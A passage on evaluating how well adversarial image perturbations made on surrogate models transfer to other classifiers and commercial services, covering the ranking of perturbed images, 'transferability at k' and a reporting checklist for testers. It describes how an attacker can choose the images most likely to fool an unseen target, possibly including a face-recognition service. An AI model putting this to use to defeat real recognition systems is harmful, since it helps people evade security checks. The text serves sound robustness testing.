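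The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Their attack leaves images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference between models can undo the effect. Attacks that push further past the boundary may be more predictable. In the digit results, altered versions of the same original digit had similar transfer rates, with a typical spread of 2 percentage points, compared with 18 across all the images. So some originals were consistently easier to attack than others, at least on average over many targets. This is also a reason to expect savings from pairing.

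*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Elovici also co-wrote, uses such differences. The researchers made images on one surrogate and scored them on three other public models. An image's score is 1 minus the average probability that the three models give the correct class, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.8. Choosing the highest-scoring images instead of random ones raised the success rate from about 20% to near the highest possible, and in some cases to 100%.

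Levy and colleagues nearly always used different architectures for the surrogate, the scoring models and the target, so their experiments are a fair test of an attacker who doesn't know the target's design. But all the models in each experiment learned from the same kind of data, and none was a commercial service. The method also works best for an attacker who can choose among many pictures, and someone who has to use their own face can choose only among altered versions of it.

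*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites the 2021 result as a reason to test attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The description of each attacker should also include what the attacker loses by failing. If a failed attempt loses an attacker nine times what a success would gain, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 90%. An attacker who can identify a few images that almost always work may meet that threshold even when the average transfer rate is 20%.

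Levy and colleagues therefore propose transferability at k, the success rate among the k images with the highest scores. If 20% of all images succeed against a service but 9 of the top 10 do, the overall rate understates the danger from an attacker who submits only the top-scoring images. A tester can calculate transferability at k from the same responses if they record the scores before the first query.

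### Reporting checklist

- The claim (level, ranking or worst case), the forecast and the date the tester recorded it.
- The service, any model name, the dates of all runs and what the tester knew about the model's origin.
- The surrogates, attack settings and held-out public models.
- The perturbation budget and the measured L2 size of the changes.
- The number of original pictures, their source and any exclusions.
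- The scoring rule, with its label mapping and threshold or its judge model.
- Success or error rates for the clean, noise and attack versions, with margins of error.
- For each pair of attacks, the number of pictures on which only one succeeded.
- Zero-query results, separate from results with feedback, and the number of queries, including those spent on failures and on choosing a surrogate.
- The forecast's error in level and in ranking, beside a simple rival forecast.
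- Every attack and service tested, including those with poor results, and the saved responses where the provider allows it.
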